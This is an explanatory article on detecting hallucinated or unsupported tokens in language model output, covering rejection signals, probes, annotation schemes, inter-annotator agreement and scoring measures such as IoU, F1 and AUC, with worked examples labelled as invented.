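# Detecting hallucinated or unsupported tokens in language model output with learned rejection signals

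## Unsupported text, false text and a model's signals of doubt

In research on language models, a hallucination is generated text that the model had no basis for. A detector can grade a whole answer or try to identify the exact words that are unsupported. Identifying words requires a score for each one, which can come from the model itself. Researchers can train a model to decline when it has no basis for the next word, or they can search its internal states for signs of doubt.

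In *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023) examined how BART, a language model trained to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, summarised an article about a planned cancer research centre in Manchester. The chief executive of a partner hospital trust is quoted welcoming "the funding", but the article never gives the amount. The model's six best candidate summaries were identical sentences about an award to the University of Manchester, except for the sum: £3.5m, £1.3m, £1.2m, £1.5m, £5m and £4.5m.

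BART learned this from its training data, XSum, which pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries written by BBC journalists. The journalist's summary of the Manchester article puts the funding at £12.8m, a figure that isn't in the article either. A model trained on enough pairs like this learns to include an amount when it summarizes a funding story, whether or not the story gives one.

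### How a model arrives at a word

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in everything that comes before (for a summariser, the source document and the summary so far) and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one, adds it to the text, and the model takes the next step. The probability of a whole summary y, given a source x, is the product of the steps:

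p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Ordinary training pushes up the probability of each token in the human-written summary, £12.8m included.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one step. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible token, and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Suppose the model has just written "awarded £" and only four continuations have any probability. (The numbers below are invented, and each sum counts as a single token.)

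| Next token | If the article states £3.5m | If the article states no sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5m | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 1.3m | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 1.2m | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 5m | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.17 nats | 1.28 nats |

The right-hand entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28 nats, with one term per row. Entropy would be zero if one token had all the probability, and ln 4, about 1.39 nats, if the four shared it equally, so the right-hand column is close to guessing at random among the four. Real models usually split an amount such as "3.5m" into several tokens, and its probability is then the product of theirs. For example, 0.5 for "3", 0.8 for ".5" and nearly 1 for "m" would give the 0.40 in the table.

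High entropy is not a reliable sign of hallucination, because entropy is also high where the choice of word doesn't affect the facts. A summary of the Manchester article could begin with "Plans", "A", "The" or "Details", and high entropy over these words doesn't indicate factual doubt. Entropy can also be low where an error begins. Cao and colleagues point out that BART gives high probability to the phrase "has been awarded", which commits the sentence to a sum. The entropy rises only after this phrase, when the sentence already needs a sum.

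### Unsupported is not the same as false

Text is unsupported when a reader could not infer it from the source document the model received. A word that does not appear in the source can still be supported, since a summary may use a new word for something that plainly follows from the source. Text is non-factual when it is false about the world. Text has one of these properties without the other more often than one might expect.

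*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes an article on asylum quotas that refers only to "Mr Juncker". In its summary, BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were not in the article, but both were correct. Content that is true but unsupported by the source is called a factual hallucination.

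| | True of the world | False about the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the source** | A summary names Edinburgh Zoo's panda, Tian Tian, as the article does | Invented example: an article misprints a bridge's opening year as 1987 instead of 1978, and the summary repeats 1987 |
| **Unsupported by the source** | "Jean-Claude", added to "Mr Juncker" | £3.5m for the Manchester research centre |

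Comparing output with the source cannot catch the misprinted bridge. The labelling scheme in the 2021 paper has no category for it, because annotators checked an item against the outside world only if the source did not support it. The cell below the bridge, for text that is both unsupported and false, also includes unsupported items that annotators could find no evidence for or against. They labelled these items non-factual, so "false" in data like these can also mean unverified.

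The Manchester article can illustrate both cells of the bottom row. Where BART wrote £3.5m, Cao and colleagues give £12.8m as an example of a factual amount. The article supports neither sum, so only a fact from outside it can show which is correct.

Cao and colleagues (2021) labelled 2,838 entities (names, places, dates, amounts and similar items) in 800 BART summaries. The source supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were factual hallucinations, which are true but unsupported by the source, and 14.8% were non-factual hallucinations, which are unsupported and false. If a perfect detector of unsupported entities were used to find false ones, about half of its flags would therefore be wrong. Cao and colleagues argue that factual hallucinations often help by adding background the reader may lack, such as who Mr Juncker is. That seems right for news, but less so for a summary of a contract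 or a patient's notes, where the reader wants what is in the document and has no quick way to tell a true addition from a false one.

The remaining 1.9% misrepresented something in the source. An article about a power station collapse mentioned a victim "from Swansea", and the summary described the collapse of the "Swansea Bay Power Station". Text that contradicts or misrepresents the source is usually called intrinsic hallucination, and text that is absent from the source, as in the Manchester example, is called extrinsic hallucination. Both terms go back to Maynez and colleagues (2020), and both kinds of text are unsupported. A detector that only checks whether each entity appears in the source would catch the £3.5m but miss the Swansea error, because the word "Swansea" is in the article. Cao and colleagues dropped all 55 intrinsic cases from their experiments, so results on their data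 cover only extrinsic hallucination.

### Declining at a cost

Engineers developed the reject option, which lets a machine decline to answer when it is unsure, long before language models existed. In papers of 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and could pass a doubtful one to a person. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and declining carries a penalty c between 0 and 1. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the machine should decline whenever 1 − p is greater than c.

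If the penalty c for declining is 0.3, the model answers only when p is at least 0.7. In the invented table, a model that has seen the sum in the article has a 0.03 chance of being wrong if it writes 3.5m, so it should write it. Without the sum, its best guess has a 0.6 chance of being wrong, so it should decline. If declining carries no penalty, the model should answer only when it is certain. If the penalty is above 0.75, a model with four options should never decline, because the most likely option always has a probability of at least 0.25.

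Chow's rule gives the best decisions only if the probabilities are right, and a trained model's probabilities may be wrong. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection* (2016), proposed training one function to predict and another to decide when to decline. The loss is c when the second function declines, 1 when it accepts a wrong prediction, and 0 otherwise. Thulasidasan and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers to abstain on pictures with wrong labels. Cao and colleagues name this work as their inspiration. For a summariser, the journalist's £12.8m resembles a wrong label on a picture, because nothing in the input leads to it.

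Chatbots can also decline to answer, usually a whole question at a time, and the leading ones still differ widely in how often they guess instead. One test of factual questions counts wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

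Moving the reject option from questions to tokens brings back the difficulty with entropy. A printed character has one right reading, so a low top probability means a real risk of error. In a sentence, the top probability for the next token can be low simply because there are many good ways to continue. Chow's rule, applied to the next token, would reject "Plans" or "Details" as readily as an invented sum. A rejection signal has to be trained because a useful one must respond to missing support and ignore choices of wording.

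### Judging a position and judging a token

One way to build such a signal is to add a rejection class, an extra vocabulary entry that the model can output instead of a word. During training, the model can shift probability onto this entry, with a penalty, when the reference token seems impossible to predict. The rejection probability is the probability the model gives this entry at a given position. Cao and colleagues trained BART this way and ran it on the Manchester article. It wrote the pound sign, then the rejection marker, then the "m" of "million".

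The model computes the rejection probability from the source and the preceding words, before anything has filled the gap. It is a judgement on a position. BART's six sums all follow the same words, so at the point where the sum begins they all share one rejection probability, and the true £12.8m would share it too. A high value there means that the model has no good basis for writing any sum. It cannot mean that £3.5m is worse than £12.8m. (Later pieces of a sum are a partial exception: once the model has written "3", the rejection probability at the next position does depend on the "3".)

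The other way is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token. If the probe reads the state after the model has processed "3.5", that state reflects the word actually produced, so the probe can judge the token. In principle, it could accept £12.8m and flag £3.5m in the same position, provided the model's states contain something that distinguishes them. A probe that reads the state one step earlier can again judge only the position.

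Plain token probability is a middle case because it differs from one sum to the next, but the model computes all of these probabilities before it outputs any of the sums. In the 2021 paper, Cao and colleagues got a more useful signal from probability by measuring it after the summary was complete. They blanked out one entity and had a model estimate the probability of the missing words from the source and the summary text on both sides of the blank. The average probability was 0.763 for supported entities, 0.599 for factual hallucinations and 0.133 for non-factual ones.

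They also computed a second probability with a model that did not see the source, reasoning that if an entity is an error, seeing the source should hardly raise its probability. The two-sided estimate separated factual from non-factual entities better than one that used only the words to the left. Their explanation is that when a model works from left to right, the subject of the rest of the sentence is still undetermined, so part of the model's uncertainty concerns content and wording rather than fact. A rejection class also works from left to right and has to learn to discount that part.

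### Counting hits and false alarms

Any of these scores becomes a detector once someone sets a threshold and flags every item above it. Checking the flags against human labels takes four quantities:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that the annotators labelled hallucinated.
- Recall is the share of the items they labelled hallucinated that the detector flagged.
- The false positive rate is the share of sound items that the detector flagged.
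- The base rate is the share of all items in the text that are truly hallucinated.

All four depend on how the test defines "hallucinated". A flag on "Jean-Claude" is correct if the target is unsupported text but a false alarm if the target is non-factual text. In the 800 BART summaries, the base rate is about 30% for unsupported text, excluding the Swansea type, and about 15% for non-factual text.

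The base rate is easy to overlook because neither recall nor the false positive rate includes it. Suppose a hypothetical detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and it checks 1,000 entities of which 150 are non-factual, roughly the BART proportion. It flags 120 non-factual entities and 85 factual ones, so its precision is 59%. If a better summariser produces only 20 non-factual entities in 1,000 and the two rates hold, the detector flags 16 non-factual entities and 98 factual ones, and its precision falls to 14%.

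## Having people mark unsupported words, and how far they agree

Precision, recall and the base rate are all calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. Those labels depend on decisions made before annotation began: what to label, what counts as hallucinated, where annotators may look for evidence, what they should do when they find none, and how to combine several people's judgements. Changing any of these decisions can change a word's label.

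### Choosing the unit

Cao and colleagues built the XENT dataset by extracting the 2,838 entities from BART's summaries and having annotators judge them one at a time. The annotators didn't have to search for errors or decide where they began and ended. But XENT labels only entities, and plenty of unsupported text isn't an entity. In an example from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a language model rewriting a recipe changed the onions to be stirred in to "cooked onions". The recipe doesn't support "cooked", but annotators judging only entities wouldn't be asked about that word.

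Labels for whole sentences cover every kind of error but don't show which words are wrong. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on token-level detection, uses a dataset called HalluRAG, in which the language model GPT-4o judged each sentence of an answer. To get token labels, the researchers marked every token of a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. If the only error in a 25-token sentence is a two-token sum, 23 of the labels are wrong. A detector that flagged only the sum would have a recall of 8% on that sentence.

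Annotators can also mark any span of characters they consider hallucinated. A token then usually counts as hallucinated if it overlaps a marked span. Annotators can catch and locate "cooked" this way, but they have to find each error and decide where it ends.

Converting labels from one unit to another adds errors of its own. Maynez and colleagues (2020) had people mark hallucinated spans in XSum summaries and judge whether each summary as a whole was factual. Cao and colleagues wanted to test their detector on this data as well, so they turned the spans into entity labels with three rules:

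- In a factual summary, every entity counts as factual.
- In a non-factual summary, an entity inside a span marked as extrinsic hallucination counts as non-factual.
- Every other entity in a non-factual summary counts as factual.

Annotators had often marked an entire summary when it missed the point of the article, so correct names inside the marked span were labelled non-factual. Cao and colleagues therefore dropped any entity that fell in an extrinsic span but also appeared in the article.

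That filter can't correct the label on a true detail that is missing from the article. Suppose a summary sentence contains "Jean-Claude Juncker" and a wrong date, and an annotator marked the whole sentence. "Jean-Claude" is correct but isn't in the article, so the filter leaves it labelled non-factual. The rule for remaining entities makes the opposite mistake with intrinsic errors. It would label "Swansea Bay Power Station" factual because the name lies outside any extrinsic span.

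Detectors did worse on the converted data than on XENT. Labeling an entity non-factual whenever it was missing from the source was 81% accurate on XENT but 68% accurate on the converted data. Cao and colleagues suggest label noise as a possible reason. The summaries in the two datasets also came from different models, so noise may not explain the whole drop.

### Writing the definition

XENT's definition only had to tell annotators how to sort listed entities into four groups: supported, factual hallucination, non-factual hallucination and intrinsic hallucination. When annotators choose which spans to mark, the definition must also specify where each span ends.

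The best-known test of free marking is Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in the SemEval series on language processing. Its organisers had people mark hallucinated spans in language models' answers to questions in 14 languages, and 43 teams built systems to find the same spans. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Liu and Chen, 2025) gives an example of the boundary problem, in which an answer credits an Olympic athlete with a silver medal when she had won gold. Two annotators who both understand the error might still mark different spans, one choosing "silver" and the other "a silver medal".

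Some projects tell annotators to mark as little as possible. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change for the source to support the response. Under this rule, if "silver" is the only unsupported word in a phrase, annotators mark just that word.

The rule doesn't always pick out one span. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a passage on ultrasound scans gives 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the time for good 3D pictures and 24 to 30 weeks for the best ones. A model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". An editor could correct the two numbers or change "best" to "good". Both repairs are small, and they change different words. The RAGTruth label covers the whole eleven-word phrase, from "between" to "pictures".

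A definition can also give annotators two different criteria. Mu-SHROOM's annotators had to mark content that the reference did not support, which the definition then restated as text "more specific than it should be". Liu and Chen, who entered the competition, object that the restatement describes a different fault. Detail can be excessive without being false, and people will differ on how much is too much. In the medal example, the answer says where the Games took place as well as which Games they were. Under the restatement, an annotator could mark the place as superfluous even if it were right.

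### Evidence, and what to do without it

When the article did not support an entity, XENT's annotators searched Wikipedia or Google. BART added the location "Cardiff" to one summary, and the annotators labelled it a factual hallucination because the search confirmed it. In another summary, BART named a café "Waverley", which they labelled non-factual. They gave the same label to entities they could not verify, so a real café with no web presence would count as non-factual.

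RAGTruth's annotators compared each response with the material the model had received and marked anything that material did not support as hallucinated, even if it was true. Niu and colleagues reasoned that models often get such details wrong and that users usually tell them to stick to the source. They flagged spans that might well be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, as "implicit_true". The flag is on 1,928 of the 14,289 marked spans (13.5%), but in answers to questions the share is 25% to 37%, depending on the model. These spans belong in the data for a detector of unsupported statements but not for a detector of false ones.

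The rule for handling missing data can affect a large share of the labels. One RAGTruth task was to describe a business from a database record in which some fields were empty. Models tended to treat an empty field as "no" and write, for example, that a bar had no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues counted these claims as hallucinations and flagged them separately. Such claims account for 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's descriptions, so excluding them would have cut GPT-4's count by 59%.

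In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had people mark errors in models' answers about photographs. Their guidelines treat "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach. Annotators were told not to mark hedges such as "it looks like", because the researchers regard expressing uncertainty as good behaviour.

### Two measures of agreement

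Raw agreement is easy to misread, because two people who both label nearly everything "sound" will agree most of the time without having found a single error in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. Suppose each marks 30 of 100 entities as hallucinated and they agree on 80 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. If each marks only 12 and they still agree on 80, they have only two marked entities in common. Chance agreement is then 0.79, and kappa drops to 0.05.

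Fleiss' kappa also corrects for chance agreement, and it can be used with more than two annotators. Cao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.809 for XENT, based on four labels and 800 of the 2,838 entities. On average, 93.1% of the annotators chose the majority label. If those 800 entities had the same mix of labels as the full set, chance agreement was about 0.50, and two annotators chose the same label about 90% of the time.

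An agreement of 0.809 is high for this field. However, the five annotators were two of the paper's coauthors and three graduate students, and people who helped write a scheme will probably apply it more consistently with one another than strangers would. The figure suggests how much agreement the scheme can achieve, but a hired team would probably agree less.

For spans, the usual measure is intersection over union:

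IoU = characters that both annotators marked / characters that at least one of them marked

If one annotator marks "silver" and another marks "a silver medal", their marks share 6 of 14 characters, counting spaces, which gives an IoU of 0.43. Two people can therefore find the same error for the same reason and still score 0.43 because they placed its edges differently. In a 200-character answer, the same marks give 96% raw agreement by character and a kappa of 0.58. To interpret an agreement figure, a reader needs to know which measure it is and what it was computed over.

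### Merging the marks

Mickus and colleagues publish each annotator's marks separately, so readers can see what merging them does. One question in their data asks what the black sheep in a photograph is doing. A model replied in French that it was grazing with its head down. All three annotators classed this as invention, but one marked the entire reply (168 characters), another marked two long stretches (111 characters in total), and the third marked four shorter pieces (90 characters in total), including "mouton noir" (black sheep). The pairwise IoUs of their marks are 0.66, 0.58 and 0.54.

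| Rule for keeping a character | Characters labelled hallucinated |
|---|---|
| At least one annotator marked it | 168 |
| At least two marked it | 127 |
| All three marked it | 74 |

The middle row uses a majority vote, and the 127 characters it selects don't match any of the three people's marks. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* also uses a majority vote, taken token by token. RAGTruth had two annotators mark each response and added a third review when their marks differed considerably.

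Mu-SHROOM's organisers gave each character two labels. The hard label counts a character as hallucinated if more than half of the annotators marked it. The soft label is the share of annotators who marked it, so in the sheep reply "mouton noir" would have a soft label of 1 and the final full stop 0.33. The competition scored systems by IoU against the hard labels and by rank correlation (whether a system's scores rise and fall with the annotators') against the soft labels.

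While preparing their entry, described in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) marked the English validation set themselves and compared their marks with the official merged labels. Their mean IoU with those labels was 0.43, with individual scores ranging from 0.37 to 0.48. The team's best system reached 0.57, and they concluded that a simple prompting method with good context can detect hallucinations with "better-than-human accuracy".

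The numbers don't support that conclusion. Huang and colleagues themselves name two things that may have held the people back: they didn't have the exact reference texts that the official annotators used, and their guidelines may have differed. The system also had an advantage. It was OpenAI's GPT-4o with a prompt that software had rewritten to raise its IoU with the official labels, tuning on one half of the data and testing on the other. With its original prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.44, about the same as the people. Much of the gain could come from learning how Mu-SHROOM's annotators liked to place their marks. (Nor did every system beat the people, as the paper has it. Two versions that checked answers against a graph of facts scored 0.22 and 0.23.)

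### Does having to find the error explain the disagreement?

XENT's annotators agreed closely on entities from a ready-made list, while people marking spans in Mu-SHROOM's answers often marked different ones. This may be because people agree when the item is already identified for them, or when an error has been planted that a comparison will expose, but disagree when they have to find the error and decide where it starts and ends.

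Two datasets report how far people agree when labelling planted errors. For *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) took true sentences from Wikipedia biographies and had GPT-4 insert one error into each. Two native speakers per language saw the original and edited sentences side by side and labelled the error as a wrong entity, a wrong relation or a fabricated statement. They gave a zero if the edit contained no hallucination or had broken the grammar. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and 0.81 for Turkish. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the same design on answers and dialogue summaries for *Halluverse-M3*, with kappas from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English.

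People also seem to agree more when they are shown spans that are already marked. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset, experts marked the errors and two research assistants then reviewed the marked records. Experts and reviewers had a kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer was hallucinated and an IoU of 0.83 on the spans. A reviewer who sees a reasonable mark has little reason to move it by a word, so the IoU reflects how acceptable the marks were more than whether a second person would have drawn them.

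Other projects asked annotators to judge whole answers. Annotators then don't have to decide where an unsupported passage begins and ends, but they still have to find it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators classed 3,224 answers as supported or unfaithful, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.46 on the cases with three votes. To collect more hallucinations, the researchers had picked answers that shared few words with a human-written one, which probably also brought in many awkward paraphrases.

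| Source | What the annotators did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Labelled entities from a list | Kappa 0.81 |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues, HalluVerse25 | Compared a true sentence with an edited copy | Kappa 0.72 to 0.81 |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues, Halluverse-M3 | Compared a true text with an edited copy | Kappa 0.74 to 0.83 |
| *HalluTruthQA-4K* | Reviewed existing marks | Kappa 0.92 by answer, IoU 0.83 by span |
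| Niu and colleagues | Marked spans freely | 91.8% by response, 78.8% by span |
| *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* | Marked the smallest spans | Kappa 0.39 to 0.55 by response |
| Mickus and colleagues | Marked spans in answers about images | Alpha 0.41 to 0.57 by answer, IoU 0.32 to 0.45 by span |
| *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* | Judged whole answers | Kappa 0.46 |

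The projects in the table differ in much besides the task, so the table supports the explanation less well than it appears to. The image study is the most useful check, because the same annotators worked on three kinds of answer: random model outputs, outputs that another model had picked out as likely hallucinations, and answers that people had written with a deliberate mistake. Mickus and colleagues measured agreement on whether an answer contained any hallucination, using a version of Krippendorff's alpha that sets chance agreement at one half. Alpha was 0.41 for the random outputs, 0.46 for the likely hallucinations and 0.57 for the human-written answers. Two annotators therefore disagreed on about 30% of the random outputs and 22% of the human-written answers.

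Planting an error therefore raises agreement, but not to the kappas of the edited pairs. Annotators in the image study had no corrected version to compare with, so they still had to find the mistake. This may explain the lower agreement, but alpha and kappa are different measures, and judging a photograph may be harder than judging a sentence.

RAGTruth fits this pattern less well, because its annotators had to find errors in long responses and mark where each began and ended, yet they agreed on whether a response contained any errors 91.8% of the time. Niu and colleagues give no formula for this "consistency rate". If it is plain agreement, and each annotator flagged about 43% of responses (the share in the final data), it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8, as high as XENT's. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar fields and earned $25 an hour. Niu and colleagues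 also made the work easier by choosing everyday questions and keeping only three passages for each. Agreement by span was lower, at 78.8%.

People can disagree about whether text is supported even when they have little to locate in it. For SHROOM, the 2024 competition that preceded Mu-SHROOM, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (*SemEval-2024 Task 6*, 2024) collected 4,000 machine translations, paraphrases and dictionary definitions. Five people hired online gave a yes or no on whether each item contained only information that the reference supported. They were split on 29% to 32% of the items, depending on the part of the data. One disagreement, which marking the word wouldn't have settled, was over whether "cigarette" covers anything a person can roll and smoke or only tobacco.

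The explanation is partly right. Fixing the item in advance rules out disagreement about span boundaries and missed errors, and a side-by-side comparison also shows exactly what changed. The remaining disagreement depends on how clear-cut the errors are and who is judging. Planted errors can be very clear-cut. In one edited sentence from HalluVerse25, for example, a contemporary of Muhammad wins the Nobel Prize for Physics. High agreement on such errors is weak evidence that people would agree on the errors models make without being told to. None of these projects varied only whether people were shown what to judge. A direct test would have the same people mark spans freely in half of XENT's summaries and judge listed entities in the other half.

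### Disagreement as error and as information

Most projects treat disagreement as a fault and try to reduce it. For *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, 17 annotators did a trial round of 50 annotations per task. The researchers studied the annotators' errors and disagreements, rewrote the guidelines, and had three people annotate everything again. Even so, kappa stayed between 0.39 and 0.55. Abdaljalil and colleagues had their annotators discuss each disagreement until they agreed on one label.

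Some disagreement is clearly error. In Mu-SHROOM's Chinese data, Liu and Chen found an answer that had broken down into stray percentages and brackets. Annotators had marked some of the "%" and ")" signs as hallucinated and not others, though no interpretation would justify treating them differently. Labels like these also distort the ranking of systems. A baseline that marked every word of every answer as hallucinated came 7th of 26 on the Chinese data.

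The organisers of SHROOM argued instead that a split vote can record a real ambiguity in the text. They reread 200 judgements by ten annotators, including the five who had worked fastest, and could reconstruct a reason for every one. That is a lenient test, since one can find a reason for most answers, but a rough calculation also supports their view. If every item had a clear answer and each annotator got it wrong with probability p, five people would split three to two on a share 10p²(1 − p)² of the items. Assuming that "split" means three to two, p would have to be about 0.22 for 30% of items to be split. Such a high rate of careless errors seems unlikely, given that the organisers found a reason for every judgement they reread. Mickus and colleagues caution that, with only five annotators per item, they can't rule out that a larger group would have leaned more clearly one way.

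If disagreement among annotators is informative, soft labels keep information that a majority vote discards. The choice of label also affects which detector scores best. Huang and colleagues treated five systems as annotators and scored each word by the share of systems that flagged it. Averaged over the 14 languages, this raised correlation with the soft labels by about 5% but lowered IoU with the hard labels by about the same amount.

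Soft labels are also imprecise when there are few annotators. Three annotators allow only four possible values, and if exactly half of all readers would mark a word, the share in a sample of three typically differs from one half by 0.29 (0.22 with five). A more serious problem is that a soft label of 0.33 is ambiguous. One annotator may have marked the word "a" in "a silver medal", where the choice is a matter of taste, or a wrong date that the other two did not look up. For the date, a majority vote discards the correct mark, and the soft label gives it a weight of only 0.33.

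Only evidence can separate these cases, which is a reason to keep each person's marks along with any source they consulted. A reviewer can then check the date and settle it, while preserving the disagreement over where the marked part of "a silver medal" starts and ends. Huang and colleagues propose another way to handle disagreement over edges. Their measure, MaxIoU, scores a detector against whichever single annotator it matches best. A detector that flags "silver" gets a full score if any annotator marked exactly that word, but so does a detector that exactly matches the one annotator who was wrong.

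## Scoring a detector against marked text

Annotators mark characters, entities or whole sentences, while a detector gives a score to each token. To compare the two, researchers have to convert one into the other, and the conversion can change the result as much as a better detector would.

An invented article says that a bridge in Leeds opened in 1978 and doesn't name its designer. A model summarises it as "The bridge in Leeds opened in 1987 and was designed by Anna Holt." One annotator marks "1987" and "Anna Holt". Another sees the same two errors but marks "opened in 1987" and "designed by Anna Holt". The table shows both sets of marks, along with scores from an invented detector.

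| Token | Score | Short marks | Long marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | | |
| bridge | 0.05 | | |
| in | 0.03 | | |
| Leeds | 0.55 | | |
| opened | 0.10 | | marked |
| in | 0.15 | | marked |
| 19 | 0.35 | marked | marked |
| 87 | 0.90 | marked | marked |
| and | 0.04 | | |
| was | 0.06 | | |
| designed | 0.20 | | marked |
| by | 0.25 | | marked |
| Anna | 0.80 | marked | marked |
| Holt | 0.60 | marked | marked |
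| . | 0.01 | | |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags "Leeds", "87", "Anna" and "Holt".

### Matching marks to tokens

The simplest rule counts a token as hallucinated if it shares any character with a marked span. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* for TokenHD, a detector they trained mainly on errors in solutions to maths problems. Itkin (2026) labels whole words in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, and counts a word as hallucinated only if a marked span covers more than half of its characters.

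The two rules agree on both sets of marks above, but an annotator who marks as little as possible might mark only the last two digits of "1987". The any-overlap rule would then label the word hallucinated, while Itkin's rule would label it sound because the mark covers exactly half of it. The any-overlap rule can also label a sound word hallucinated. In many models the token for a word includes the space before it, so if a mark runs one space past "1987", the rule labels "and" hallucinated too.

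With the short marks, the detector flags four tokens and the annotator marked four, with three in common, so precision and recall are both 3/4. F1 combines them into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is also 0.75. The flags cover 16 characters and the marks cover 13 (counting the space in "Anna Holt"), with 11 in common. Together they cover 18 characters, so IoU is 11/18, or 0.61.

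Researchers can also score a detector on whole entities. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives each entity the highest score of any token in it. The paper's labelled spans are often longer than the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and a good detector may react only there. Taking the highest token score gives "1987" 0.90, "Anna Holt" 0.80 and "Leeds" 0.55, so the detector flags all three entities, two of them correctly.

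| Measure | Short marks | Long marks | Whole sentence labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token precision | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Token recall | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Token F1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Character IoU | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Entity precision | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Entity recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Four extra words in the marks cut F1 by a third and IoU by more than half, although the detector found the same errors. The entity results don't change, because adding words to a span can't lower its highest score.

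When a span takes the score of its highest-scoring token, each extra token can raise that score, so longer sound spans are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Half of the spans in one of Obeso and colleagues' test sets have five tokens or more, and about a tenth have 13 or more. Suppose each token in a sound span has an independent 2% chance of scoring above the threshold. A one-token span then has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a five-token span 10%, and a 13-token span 23%. Entity scoring also ignores everything between the entities, so a detector could flag "designed" in every sentence without being penalized.

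The last column of the table shows the effect of giving every token its sentence's label, as *CORTEX* does with HalluRAG. The 11 false labels lower recall. They also turn the detector's one mistake, "Leeds", into a hit, so precision rises to 1.

Spreading a detector's step scores over tokens causes similar problems. Min and colleagues compared TokenHD with process reward models, which grade each step of a solution, and gave every token the score of its step. On the Math-500 benchmark, the larger process reward model had an F1 of 35%, compared with 65% for the largest TokenHD. Part of that gap comes from converting step scores to token scores. A detector that correctly identified the bridge sentence as faulty and flagged all of it would have a precision of 4/15 against the short marks and an F1 of only 0.42.

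### AUC and the base rate

Unlike all of these figures, AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold. It measures how often a hallucinated token scores higher than a sound one. The short marks give 4 × 11 = 44 pairs of one hallucinated and one sound token. Only one pair is in the wrong order ("19", at 0.35, scores below "Leeds", at 0.55), so AUC is 43/44, or 0.98. With the long marks it is 51/56, or 0.91. AUC stands for "area under the curve", after the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls.

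AUC doesn't change with the number of sound tokens. Suppose the summary continues with more sound text, and each of the 11 sound scores appears nine more times, giving 110 sound tokens and still four hallucinated ones. AUC is 430/440, the same as before. But the detector now has ten false alarms and three hits, so precision drops from 75% to 23%.

Obeso and colleagues' best detectors show how much this matters in practice. On long answers they had an AUC of about 0.9 and caught about 70% of hallucinated entities at a false positive rate of 10%. Suppose one of them checks 1,000 entities of which 5% are hallucinated. It flags 35 of the 50 hallucinated entities and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Precision is 35/130, or 27%, so nearly three flags in four are wrong. In general,

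precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)),

where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate.

| Base rate | Precision at 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 50% | 88% |

With the same recall and a base rate of 5%, the false positive rate would have to fall to 3.7% for half of the flags to be correct, and to 0.4% for nine in ten to be correct. Obeso and colleagues asked their models for as many names, numbers and dates as possible to collect plenty of hallucinations, so ordinary text could easily have a lower base rate than their test data.

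### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Question it answers | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Does a random hallucinated token outscore a random sound one? | How many flags would be wrong |
| Average precision (area under the precision-recall curve) | How clean are the flags as the detector goes down its list? | Whether a high figure comes from a high base rate |
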